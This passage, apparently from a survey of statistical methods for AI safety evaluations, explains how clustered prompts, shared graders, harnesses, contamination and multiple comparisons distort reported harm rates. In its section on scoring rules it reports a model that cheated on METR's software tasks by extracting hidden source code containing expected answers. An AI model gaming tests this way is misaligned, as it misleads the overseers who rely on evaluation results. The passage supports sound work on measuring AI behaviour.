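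None of these methods was new in 2024, but Miller's paper brought them together for language-model evaluations and led to a small literature of tools and corrections. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a software library that includes a cluster bootstrap and computes an interval from an ordinary table of results. Chandrahas also says that the dominant practice is still to report one accuracy figure per model and declare the higher one better, so adoption of the methods has lagged behind the research on them.

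### When there are too few groups

Clustered standard errors are reliable only when there are many groups, because they estimate the variation between groups from the groups themselves. This matters a great deal for breakdowns. Cameron and Miller explain that the information on any one group's variance is very poor, and that the method works because averaging over groups smooths out the errors. They give no firm minimum, but "few" can mean anything from fewer than 20 to fewer than 50 groups of equal size, depending on the situation. In their later lecture slides, *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), they warn that the same problem can occur even with many groups. The invented evaluation's 40 families are therefore borderline, and its ten contexts are clearly too few.

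When there are too few groups, the intervals are too narrow, and for rare harms they tend to understate the harm. Suppose that 17.5% of all the families the developer might write have a harm rate of about 11% and the rest have a rate of zero, so that the true average is 2%. A set of 40 families will contain seven bad ones on average, but roughly 6% of sets will contain three or fewer. With so few bad families, both the estimate and the clustered standard error are too small. Even with three, the whole interval lies below 1.8%. The interval therefore falls entirely below the true average in roughly 6% of sets, while a 95% interval should do so only 2.5% of the time.

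A common partial remedy is to replace the 1.96 in the interval with a larger number from the t distribution, 2.26 for ten groups, to allow for a poorly known standard error. With both families and contexts in the calculation, this would raise the upper end of the invented interval from 4.4% to about 4.8%. The wider interval is still symmetric, so it doesn't correct the lopsidedness.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the ordinary and clustered intervals on simulated evaluations with known success rates. Both intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. They drew 100 true success rates and generated 200 datasets for each, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. Even with 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.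 When questions were grouped and samples were small, both the ordinary and the clustered intervals contained the true rate less often than they should. Only the intervals from a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups contained it as often as they should at every sample size.

Two features of the simulation favor the Bayesian model. First, Bowyer and colleagues generated the grouped data from the same kind of model that they then fitted, with the same assumptions about which rates are likely. When they checked other assumptions, the Bayesian intervals generally still covered the truth at least as often as the standard ones. Second, results within each simulated group were very similar. The settings imply a typical ρ of around 0.6, far above the 0.1 in the invented evaluation, and a clustered interval would perform better if results within groups were less similar. Bowyer and colleagues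 don't dispute that the usual formulas work for tests with thousands of examples.

A Bayesian model with groups built in is called hierarchical. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has developed a general version. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) models the log-odds of an outcome as a sum of effects. For the invented evaluation, the log-odds of a harmful response could be the sum of an overall level, an effect of the family and an effect of the context. The model treats the family effects as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution's width along with everything else.

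As a result, the estimate for each cell also uses data from the others, which statisticians call partial pooling. Suppose a new family has only 15 responses, and the overall rate of 2% and the ρ of 0.1 are known. In the simplest model of this type, the estimate for the family is a weighted average of its own rate and the overall rate, with a weight of 15/(15 + 9) = 62.5% on its own rate, where 9 is 1/ρ − 1. One harmful response out of 15 then gives an estimate of 4.9% instead of 6.7%, and no harmful responses gives 0.75% instead of zero. Both estimates are more believable than the raw rates. With 150 responses, the family's own rate gets 94% of the weight, so pooling makes little difference when there is plenty of data.

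Luettgau and colleagues also argue for reporting the probability that a model is below a threshold, rather than just whether its score is. In their example, a developer sets a danger threshold at 25% correct answers, and a model that scores 24.9% is hardly safer than one that scores 25.1%. For the invented evaluation, a rough bell-curve calculation that assumes little about the true rate beforehand gives a 92% chance that the rate is below 3% if only families vary, and 79% if contexts vary as well. Treating all 6,000 responses as independent would raise that chance to nearly 100%.

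Hierarchical models require analysts to choose prior distributions and check that the computation has converged, and Luettgau and colleagues consider this quality control demanding. Priors matter most where there is the least data. Ten contexts provide little information about how much contexts in general differ, so two analysts with different priors on that variation could report noticeably different intervals. A hierarchical model shows this uncertainty but can't replace data from untested contexts.

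*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods on real test results: ordinary intervals, a bootstrap of single items, a cluster bootstrap and hierarchical Bayesian models. The first two methods ignored the groups and gave biased estimates that could make AI models look different when they weren't. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the groups, but its estimates shifted a lot with the amount of data. In the test of AI agents, the hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. The paper promotes these models and distributes them through the HiBayES software, so a comparison by someone who doesn't already favor one of the methods would be useful.

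There is no consensus yet on the best tool. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a package for small evaluations that uses only non-Bayesian methods, although it describes Bayesian ones as more principled for small samples. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) uses Bayesian methods for tests with repeated answers and suggests adding answers until the intervals are narrow enough. That stopping rule can mislead when the claim is about requests in general, because more answers to the same questions narrow the interval for those questions without reducing the uncertainty about other questions.

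### What developers report

Readers of a system card can apply these corrections only if it gives the number and size of the groups and how similar the results were within them. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) shows how much such details can matter, using an old example, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic reported that, on four of 328 held-out prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. If the prompt is the unit of analysis, the rate is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

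But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Users receive responses, so a claim about deployment concerns the rate per response, and Kaur points out that nobody can calculate that rate from the card, because it counts the four prompts and not the harmful responses to them. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, there could have been between 4 and 20 harmful responses, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. The card does mention that one of the four prompts drew harmful responses in about half of its samples, which Kaur notes is a description of intraclass correlation in words.

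Kaur also reviewed nine public documents from developers of frontier models. Only one result in them had both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials, and no result had the information on dependence needed to interpret it. Kaur calls the review preliminary and plans to publish the full audit separately, so these tallies may change.

Kaur's proposed reporting template includes the unit of analysis, the number of trials and of harmful outcomes in that unit, the number of responses per prompt, ρ, and the effective sample size. It also includes two intervals, an exact one that treats the trials as independent and one from a model that allows for grouping. Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the formula for independent trials. The design effect describes variance, and 377 effective responses don't behave exactly like 377 independent ones. The intervals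 for the invented evaluation in this section use that formula with the effective sample size, so they are approximations.

Some recent cards include enough information for a partial correction. Anthropic published a margin of 5 points for the election test in the first section, which used 120 conversations from twelve scenarios. If ρ were 0.1, the 120 conversations would give as much information as 63 independent ones, and the margin would be 7 points. If ρ were 0.3, about what Miller's figures imply for MGSM, they would give as much as 32, and the margin would be nearly 10 points. Outsiders have to guess which value is closer, but Anthropic could calculate ρ from the 120 verdicts it already has.

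## Why do one model's results move together across prompts, subgroups and contexts?

The intraclass correlation ρ measures how alike the results in a group are, but not why they are alike, and the remedy depends on the reason. If prompts resemble each other, writing more families reduces the error, but more families wouldn't correct for a grader that misses half of all harmful responses. Such a grader is also hard to detect from ρ. Suppose it had graded the invented evaluation and found the same 120 harmful responses. The true rate would be 4%, and every family and context would look half as harmful as it is. ρ would also be lower than with a perfect grader, so the results would look more independent than they are.

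Cells can have several things in common besides the truth of the headline claim:

| Shared factor | Results that it moves together | What would break the link |
|---|---|---|
| Similar wording, or a weakness that several prompts expose | Prompts in one family, in every context | More families |
| Test material in the training data | Every cell that uses the material | Newly written prompts |
| One grader or scoring rule | Every cell | Checks by hand, or a different rule |
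| One test harness | Every cell run through it | A second harness |
| Contact between runs | Every run within reach | Isolating the runs |

### Similar prompts and shared failure points

As Kaur points out, developers usually write test prompts from a modest number of templates, so some resemblance between prompts is inevitable. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) looked for the effects of this resemblance in four benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. In ANLI, models judge whether one statement follows from another; in HellaSwag, they choose the most likely continuation of an event; in CommonsenseQA, they answer questions that test everyday knowledge; and in CNN/Daily Mail, they summarize news stories. The researchers gave 1,005 to 1,221 prompts from each benchmark to between 8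 and 14 models.

Ailem and colleagues then wrote each prompt's results as a row with one entry per model. On the first three benchmarks, an entry is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Two prompts have similar rows if the same models get both right and the same models get both wrong. To test whether the rows were more alike than chance would produce, they shuffled each model's results at random among the prompts. Shuffling leaves every model's overall accuracy unchanged but breaks any link between prompts. They repeated this many times and compared the real similarities with the shuffled ones.

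The whole distribution of similarities differed clearly between the real and shuffled results on all three benchmarks, with p-values of about 0.00002. Tests of single summary figures gave mixed results. The average similarity, for example, had p-values between 0.5 and 0.6 on two of the three measures. One of those two tests could not have detected a difference, because it measured similarity as the share of models for which two prompts had the same result, and shuffling a model's results doesn't change how many pairs of prompts agree for that model. On CNN/Daily Mail, where scores are continuous, the average similarity was significantly higher than in the shuffled data.

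Shuffling also removes the pattern created by differences in question difficulty. Most models get the easy questions right, which makes rows alike even if the prompts have nothing else in common. The test therefore shows that results aren't random across prompts, but not that the prompts form families.

Model rankings also depended on how much weight each prompt received. Ailem and colleagues grouped prompts that had similar results across models and reweighted them in several ways, such as keeping only one prompt from each group. Some models moved by as many as five places, though some of this movement may be chance, because a test with fewer prompts is noisier. They also tried 100,000 random sets of weights, which shifted scores by up to 10% on three of the benchmarks and up to 3% on CNN/Daily Mail.

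That 10% is weaker evidence of dependence than it seems. Weighting at random in this way is the Bayesian bootstrap, a standard method of estimating ordinary sampling error. For a model with 50% accuracy on 1,200 unrelated questions, 100,000 random weightings would move the score by as much as 6 points either way.

Ailem and colleagues expected similar wording to explain why prompts had similar results. They compared the prompts' meanings using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. Similar embeddings predicted similar results only on CNN/Daily Mail, where stories about the economy, for instance, tended to get similar scores. On ANLI, the similarity of the prompts' text didn't predict similar results, but prompts did have similar results when people gave similar explanations of why a model got them wrong. Several of these explanations were that the model couldn't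 do the arithmetic. The paper concludes that shared failure points probably matter more than shared wording.

A breakdown by topic can put questions that need the same skill in different rows. For example, a model that can't add would fail both a question about football losses and one about company losses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are also correlated across different models, and more so for accurate models and for models from the same developer.

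Later work has estimated how much information is lost to this resemblance. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, grouped prompts by their text and analyzed each model separately, so their results bear directly on one model's errors. They ran four sets of attack prompts from Garak, a security-testing tool, 25 times each on two small models. Counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Accounting for the groups also improved predictions of held-out results. Wording seems to matter more here than in Ailem's benchmarks, perhaps because attack prompts are often close variants of one another.

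The correction can change how two models compare. In one set of attacks, the plain average success rate was 31% against Mamba-2.8B and 21% against Pythia-2.8B. When prompts were grouped by one measure of text similarity, the rates were 26% and 24%. When the groups were labeled by hand, the order reversed, with rates of 20% and 23%. Part of this change arises because every group counts equally, whatever its size, so the average measures something different. Grouping by text similarity also narrowed the interval for Mamba from 22–40% to 24–28%, whereas allowing for groups in the invented evaluation widened its interval. Llewellyn and colleagues' interval is for the average over the groups already in the test and doesn't account for groups missing from it.

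Reusing the same prompts in several contexts also reduces the amount of independent evidence. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) tested Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It put the same 350 prompts to eight versions of the model under three sets of guardrails and collected 8,830 responses. Responses to the same prompt were correlated (intraclass correlation 0.171), so the full set was worth about 1,716 independent responses, and the published intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. The differences between generations of the model remained in an analysis that accounted for this correlation.

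By contrast, *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found almost no correlation left between questions, on average, after fitting a statistical model that gives each language model an ability. On HellaSwag and a science test called ARC, only about 1% of pairs of questions had a leftover correlation above 0.20, which the paper attributes to shared templates or overlapping topics. But 1% of pairs can still matter. In the invented evaluation, only 4,200 of the 179,700 possible pairs of prompts (2.3%) come from the same family, so even very strong dependence within families would affect few pairs.

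### Test material seen in training

If a developer's training data includes the test prompts or close copies of them, which researchers call contamination, the model may have learned to handle those prompts without getting better at similar ones. Suppose 20 of the 40 families in the invented evaluation come from a public benchmark that was in the training data. The model gives no harmful responses to those families and has a 4% rate on the other 20, so the average is 2%. Because every context uses all 40 families, each of the ten rows also shows about 2%. The rows agree, but they all understate the 4% rate the model would have on new families. Splitting the results by whether each family was public, instead of by context, would expose the problem.

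Contamination is harder to measure in practice. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) ranked 39 models in *MÖVE*, a German-language benchmark for public administration, first on public datasets alone and then on public and private datasets together. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 for summarization and 0.88 for question answering, but 31% of models moved at least five places in summarization and 41% in question answering. Both rankings include the public data, so the correlations overstate how well public and private tests agree.

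The difference may have nothing to do with contamination. The private datasets cover different subjects, one of them has only 40 samples, and Dalerci and colleagues say they haven't verified contamination for any model. A cleaner test would compare published prompts with new ones written from the same templates, because the two sets would differ mainly in whether the model could have seen them.

### One grader and one scoring rule

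Running a judge model again does little to correct its errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had each language model rate the correctness of each answer ten times. Because a model tended to repeat its mistakes, the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the most consistent model, doubling the ratings to twenty raised the figure only from 1.116 to 1.123. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that even nine different judge models were worth only about two independent ones.

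A judge's errors often come from applying the same standard everywhere. Dalerci and colleagues used GPT-4o Mini to judge whether answers were faithful to a source text. It gave the lowest score of three judges on 90% of a sample of answers. It marked an answer as unfaithful unless the source stated the causal link explicitly, even if the answer matched the reference answer exactly. If a developer used this judge for every row of a breakdown, the scores would probably all be low, and a reader could mistake the judge's strictness for a general weakness of the evaluated model.

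The scoring rule can matter even more than the grader. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates frontier models, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways from the same runs:

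| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The estimate changes by a factor of more than 20, although the model did the same things in each case. The interval for the usual rule doesn't include either of the other estimates, because it covers chance variation under that rule and not the choice of rule. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, partly because discarding the attempts in which the model cheated leaves no data for several informative long tasks. If someone split these results by type of task, counting cheating as success would raise every row in which the model cheated, but this shared rise would be no evidence about whether the rule was right.

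### One test harness

A harness is the software that sends a test's prompts to the model, adds standing instructions, provides any tools the model needs and collects the answers. METR believes that its harness's instructions and the exact wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the harness can change the model's behavior as well as its score. A harness can also reveal to the model that it is being tested, which could affect every disaggregated result at once.

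*Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) shows how much the wording of a standing instruction can matter. Google's Gemma3 27B scored the research quality of 2,780 health and life sciences articles, using 58 similar prompts. Among prompts that meant the same thing, the correlation between the model's scores and a human reader's ranged from 0.176 to 0.279. Nobody could tell in advance which wording would do best. Most developers would choose one and use it throughout, so that choice would affect every row of a breakdown by subject area.

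Testing other models on the same harness may not reveal the problem. The prompt wordings that worked best for Gemma3 were close to the worst for a small ChatGPT model and made little difference to two other models.

### Runs that influence each other

All corrections for grouping assume that at least some units are independent. Clustered standard errors, for example, treat the groups as independent of each other. This assumption fails if an agent can leave a file that later runs can read, because results can then depend on each other across the groups the analyst defined, which statisticians call interference.

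In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined a July 2026 case at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used a shared message board, according to Greenblatt's summary (2026). Because the agents shared this board, counting their runs as 1,200 independent observations would be a mistake.

The size of the error from treating runs as independent depends on how similar contact has made them. If every pair among 1,200 runs had a correlation of 0.05, the design-effect formula would give an effective sample size of about 20. Adding runs to the same pool would barely increase that number, but adding a second such pool that had no contact with the first would double it.

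### Correlation across models is not clustering within one

People often use two different correlations to judge whether results are independent. One is across models, where those that score well on one test tend to score well on another. The other is within a single model, whose errors may cluster in certain prompts or cells. Either correlation can be large when the other is zero.

Suppose 50 models differ only in their overall accuracy, which is between 50% and 95%. Each model has the same chance of answering every question correctly, regardless of its other answers. Scores on any two long tests would be almost perfectly correlated across the 50 models. But each model's errors would still be random, so 6,000 responses from one model would count as 6,000 independent observations.

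Suppose instead that each prompt family has a 17.5% chance of being a weak spot for any given model, independently of the others. The harm rate is 11% in weak spots and zero elsewhere. Results on two different families would be uncorrelated across models. But each model's harmful responses would be concentrated in its own weak spots, with a ρ of about 0.1, so 6,000 responses would again give only as much information as about 377 independent ones.

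As with conditional independence, only correlation that remains once the model's quality is fixed weakens the results as evidence. A simple formula separates it from the correlation that quality itself produces. In one of the models that *AI Cartography* (2026) compares, the score of model *i* on item *j* is

*y*ᵢⱼ = λⱼ*g*ᵢ + εᵢⱼ,

where *g*ᵢ is the model's general ability, λⱼ is how strongly the item depends on it, and εᵢⱼ is whatever is left. Across many models, *g* varies and makes scores rise and fall together. For one model, *g* is a fixed number, so any clustering of its errors has to come from the ε terms.

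Factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities behind many scores, consistently finds a large general factor, *g*. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites work by Ilić and Gignac in which twelve tests had an average correlation of 0.73 across 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for those in different categories.

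Some of this agreement reflects progress over time. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark, which raises the correlations. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) looked at shorter periods and found that one component explained 92% of the variance on four benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% from September 2024 on. The later figure comes from four models, so Krakauer does not treat the drop as established. The models are also not independent samples, because they learn from overlapping internet text and developers optimize for known benchmarks.

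More detailed analyses find more than one factor. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the main component explained about half the variance. A second, barely significant component distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which were relatively good at agentic tasks and weak at vision and advanced mathematics. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) fitted three factors to individual questions from six benchmarks. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models resist common misconceptions, loaded mainly on its own factor. A model's general ability may therefore be a poor guide to how truthful it is, and perhaps to other behavior that matters for safety.

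Even if a single factor explained all the correlation between benchmarks, it wouldn't settle whether one model's results are independent evidence. If two benchmarks each have a correlation of 0.85 with general ability and nothing else connects them, their correlation with each other is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72. This is almost exactly Epoch AI's median, so general ability could account for all of the correlation between benchmarks, and none would remain for a single model, whose general ability is fixed. But these analyses mostly use one average score per benchmark, so they can't detect errors that cluster within a benchmark. A more serious problem is that they can't separate shared artifacts from ability. If contamination or a lenient grader raised all of one model's scores, that model would get a higher *g*.

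Epoch AI also notes that benchmark scores might move together because one underlying ability drives them all, or because developers work on many unrelated abilities at the same time, and that the scores would look much the same in either case. The same ambiguity affects safety tests. Low rates of harmful responses about fraud, self-harm and weapons could reflect a general tendency to avoid harm, or three separate rounds of training. Only a general tendency would give much reason to expect a low rate for a fourth, untested kind of harm.

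Models with higher accuracy on familiar data also tend to have higher accuracy on unfamiliar data, a finding known as "accuracy on the line". The phrase comes from a 2021 paper by John Miller, Rohan Taori and colleagues, in which the two accuracies fell close to a straight line for many image classifiers. Models can lie on such a line and still all do much worse on the unfamiliar data, so the pattern supports claims about which model is better more strongly than claims about how well any one model will do.

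*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) removes this pattern before comparing tests. It tests saved versions of one model from different points in its training on several unfamiliar datasets. It then subtracts the performance predicted from accuracy on familiar data and checks whether a version that does better than predicted on one dataset also does so on another. This is closer to what a reader of a breakdown needs, but it still compares versions of a model rather than the errors of a single version.

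### Tests of one ability can disagree

Models don't always rank in the same order on two tests with the same label. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The validity of evaluation results*, studied compositional generalization, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. They tested six modeling approaches on four datasets, divided into training and test material in 18 ways. The ranking of the approaches varied by dataset, although the datasets' creators had all meant to measure the same ability.

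Sharing a data source predicted agreement between two tests' rankings better than sharing a definition of compositionality did. Datasets written by people also agreed with one another more than synthetic ones did, and the choice of vocabulary could strongly affect the conclusions. The tests ranked only six approaches, so a few close scores could account for some of the disagreement. Still, the result suggests that when two cells built from the same source agree, the source may be responsible.

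Wording can also make one model's results differ from each other, and its effect varies between models. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) ranked adjectives by how much each one in a prompt affected a model's responses. The rankings for different model families were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12 between phi-3 and llama-3-70b and −0.04 between deepseek-r1 and o3. The exception was a correlation of 0.44 between o3 and gpt-4o-mini, both made by OpenAI. A prompt family that exposes a weakness in one model may therefore miss weaknesses in another.

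Dalerci and colleagues found smaller effects. They had 15 models summarize 850 European Union legal documents under three versions of the instructions. A typical model's score varied by 0.034 between versions, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Some models moved by as many as seven places in the ranking, but mostly in the middle, where scores were close. The best and worst groups stayed separate.

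The wording of the instructions matters fairly little for choosing between models. But the gap between models is irrelevant to a claim that one model's score is above a fixed threshold. Across MÖVE's summarization tests, which use a slightly different mix of datasets and metrics, the typical 95% interval for a model's score was 0.015 wide, and changing the instructions moved the score by more than twice that.

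## What does a breakdown reveal that an average hides?

A shared grader or harness explains differences between cells less easily than it explains agreement. If the same prompts and grader give a harm rate of 1% in one deployment context and 20% in another, something about the contexts probably affects the rate, which the average could not have shown. A breakdown can therefore refute or narrow a headline claim even when it adds little confirmation.

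### Averages that hid a failing group

The best-known example comes from software that labels a photographed face as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial products on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products had these error rates:

| Group | Share of photographs | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
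|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The bottom row shows that Microsoft's product was right about 94% of the time overall. A buyer who saw only that figure would not know that the product made no errors on lighter-skinned men but got one in five darker-skinned women wrong. Splitting the results by gender or skin tone alone would still have hidden part of the problem, since the error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people.

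Chance can't explain a gap this large. The test included about 270 darker-skinned women, so the 95% interval for Microsoft's 20.8% error rate is roughly 16% to 26%. Photo quality was a more serious worry, because the European pictures tended to be sharper and to vary less in pose. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison within South Africa alone. There, Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and made no other errors. They concluded that image quality doesn't fully explain the gap, but left open whether the cause was skin color itself or something that goes with it, such as facial shapes rare in the training data.

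*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found a smaller gap of this kind in a language model. It tested one open-weight model on harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, in English and in machine translations into five other languages. The model gave no unsafe responses to the 75 English prompts, but it gave between 5 and 8 in each of the other languages, for a total of 35 out of 375 (9.3%). The English results are consistent with a claim that the model never complies with these requests, but the results in each of the other five languages contradict it.

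The evidence from any one language is fairly weak. Tagalog had five unsafe responses, and if the model were equally safe in both languages, all five would be in Tagalog 1 time in 32. The five languages also share the same 75 prompts, so they aren't five separate confirmations of the gap. One small classifier labeled every response, and if it makes more mistakes outside English, some of the gap could come from labeling errors.

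*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a larger test, run by safety institutes from several countries, that covered two models, ten languages and five categories of harm. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in Kiswahili. If they had differed only there, an average over the ten languages would have shown a gap of about 3 points. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* also notes that Kenya took part but didn't choose the models or define the measures. This matters because a breakdown can only expose differences between the cells its designers thought to include.

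### A different mix can change or reverse an average

Buolamwini and Gebru built their own set of photographs partly because existing ones contained so few darker-skinned women. IJB-A, a face dataset released by the US government, had 4.4% darker-skinned women and 59.4% lighter-skinned men. With IJB-A's mix and the error rates in the table, the overall error for the same Microsoft product would have been 2.2% instead of 6.3%.

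The mix of people in a test set can also change which product looks better. Face++ had a higher overall error rate than Microsoft but did much better on darker-skinned men. Among darker-skinned people, Face++ would have had the lower error rate in any group that was more than 72% male.

In these examples no product was better in every cell. But a model can have a lower harm rate than its predecessor in every cell and still have a higher rate overall. Suppose a developer monitors an old and a new model in real use:

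| Context | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 80 harmful of 8,000 (1.0%) | 10 harmful of 2,000 (0.5%) |
| Agent tasks | 100 harmful of 2,000 (5.0%) | 320 harmful of 8,000 (4.0%) |
| All responses | 180 of 10,000 (1.8%) | 330 of 10,000 (3.3%) |

The new model is safer in both contexts, but its overall rate has nearly doubled, so a claim of "below 3%" is no longer true. The rate rose because people use the new model mostly for agent tasks, where both models do worse. This is Simpson's paradox, which *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) defines as an association that reverses or disappears within subgroups. Its example is a drug that seems to help patients overall but harms those in every age group.

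One model can beat another in every cell and still have a worse average only if the two were tested on different mixes of prompts. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, is therefore mainly a risk in monitoring data and in comparisons between tests with different contents.

Anyone planning for the harm the new model will do needs the overall rate, 3.3%, because that is the rate its users experience. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) roughly treats the overall rate as wrong in the case of a university department that admits a smaller share of all applicants than another department but a larger share of both its science and its humanities applicants. That seems right for judging the department's fairness. Comparing within contexts can also mislead. If the new model turns chats into agent tasks without being asked, the shift toward the riskier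 context is one of its effects, and a comparison within contexts leaves it out.

Researchers sometimes use the term "Simpson's paradox" for effects milder than a reversal. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested whether training a language model to be less biased about one attribute made it more biased about others. The overall results showed no sign of this, but splitting them by context showed that bias about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability had become significantly worse in ambiguous contexts. The paper calls this Simpson's paradox, though an average can hide such a change just by diluting it.

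Changes in a benchmark's mix of questions matter most when two models are nearly tied. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) changed the mix in five benchmarks and checked whether models within one percentage point of each other swapped places. On four of the five, they swapped more often than after comparable random changes. The difference was 7.5 to 23.1 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, by one method of estimation, and larger by the paper's main method. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found pairs of models with similar overall accuracy but quite different strengths.

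### What one bad cell refutes

The invented evaluation found 120 harmful responses in 6,000, an average of 2%. All 120 could have come from a single prompt family, which would then have a harm rate of 80%, or from a single deployment context, which would then have a rate of 20%. A claim about the average can therefore be true even if one family or context has a very high harm rate, as long as the average uses the right weights.

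A claim about every cell is different, because one cell can refute it. Suppose one context has 36 harmful responses out of 600, a rate of 6%. If responses were independent, a context with a true rate of 3% would produce at least that many less than once in 5,000 tries. Allowing for a correlation of 0.1 within families widens the interval to between 3.1% and 8.9%, which still excludes 3%. So the claim that every context is below 3% is almost certainly false, however well the model did in the other nine.

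This evaluation could easily refute the claim that every family's rate of harmful responses is below 3%, but it has almost no chance of establishing the claim, even if it is true. With 150 responses from a family, a developer can show with 95% confidence that the family's rate is below 3% only if none of the responses is harmful. A family with a true rate of 2% would produce no harmful responses about 5% of the time, so the chance that all 40 families would do so at that rate is practically zero.

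A poor result in one category usually narrows a claim about a model's disposition instead of refuting it outright. After the HarmBench result, "the model refuses harmful requests" might become "the model refuses harmful requests in English". The narrower claim would still need a test on new data, because it came from the HarmBench data.

### False alarms

Some cells will look bad by chance. Suppose all 40 families in the invented evaluation have a true harm rate of 2% and responses are independent. A family is then expected to have 3 harmful responses out of 150. The chance that a given family has 7 or more is 3.2%, so the chance that at least one of the 40 does is

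1 − (1 − 0.032)⁴⁰ = 73%.

Seven out of 150 is 4.7%, more than double the true rate. A reader who saw only that row would probably think the developer had found a weakness. The problem is worse in smaller cells. Of the 400 combinations of family and context, with 15 responses each, about 14 would have two or more harmful responses by chance, a rate of at least 13%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of cells. With an accepted risk of 5% and 40 families, the threshold for each family is 0.125%. The developer then flags a family only if it produces at least 10 harmful responses, and the chance of any false alarm falls from 73% to about 4%.

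A strict correction also makes the developer miss more real problems. A family with a true rate of 5% would reach 7 harmful responses 63% of the time but 10 only 22% of the time. Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on what the developer does after a flag. It makes little sense if the developer only rereads some transcripts, because a false alarm then does little harm. A false alarm does much more harm if the developer publishes a claim that the model is unsafe on some topic.

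A less strict method, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged families. The analyst calculates the probability of each family getting at least its observed count by chance, then ranks the families from lowest probability to highest. The threshold is 0.125% for the first family, 0.25% for the second, 0.375% for the third, and so on. The analyst finds the last family whose probability is at or below its threshold, then flags it and every family ranked before it. If the four worst families had 11, 10, 9 and 9 harmful responses and no other had more than 7, this method would flag all four, while Bonferroni would flag only two.

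Correcting for multiple comparisons can remove most of the differences a breakdown seems to show. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports an average safety score of 73.2% across ten kinds of risk, with individual scores ranging from 8.7% to 100%, but found no model significantly better or worse than another after correction. Twenty models make 190 pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about nine or ten false alarms on average even if all the models were equally safe. The lack of significant differences doesn't show that the models are equally safe, and the paper links this result to its sample size.

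### Choosing cells after seeing the results

If the developer reports the rate of whichever family looks worst, that rate will be too high. With 40 families that all have a true rate of 2%, the worst measured rate will be about 4.8% on average. If the developer then retrains the model to fix that family and runs the family's prompts again, the rate will fall to about 2% on average even if the retraining did nothing.

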